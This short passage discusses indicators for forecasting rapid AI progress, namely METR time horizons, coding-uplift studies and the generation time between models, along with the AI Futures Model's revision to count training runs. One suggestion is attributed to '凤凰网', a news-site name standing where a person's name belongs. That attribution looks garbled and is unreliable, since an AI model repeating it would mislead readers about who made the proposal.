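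Some early indicators, such as METR's time horizons, are becoming harder to use. Longer tasks cost METR much more to create and to time people on, and Kokotajlo worried that METR might practically give up measuring time horizons by 2027, just when a steep rise would matter most. He would prefer a good study of coding uplift every six months.

Another indicator is generation time, the interval between one AI model and the next. Until August 2026, the AI Futures Model left the training run out of this interval, so better algorithms improved the simulated AI without anyone having to train a new system. Including the training run made very fast takeoffs less likely, and the forecasters warned that they might have missed similar delays. 凤凰网 suggests checking whether AI's help with code and experiments gets the next model finished sooner, and then whether that model shortens the following cycle.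 Companies could report these intervals, as Ord proposes, without revealing how they train their models.
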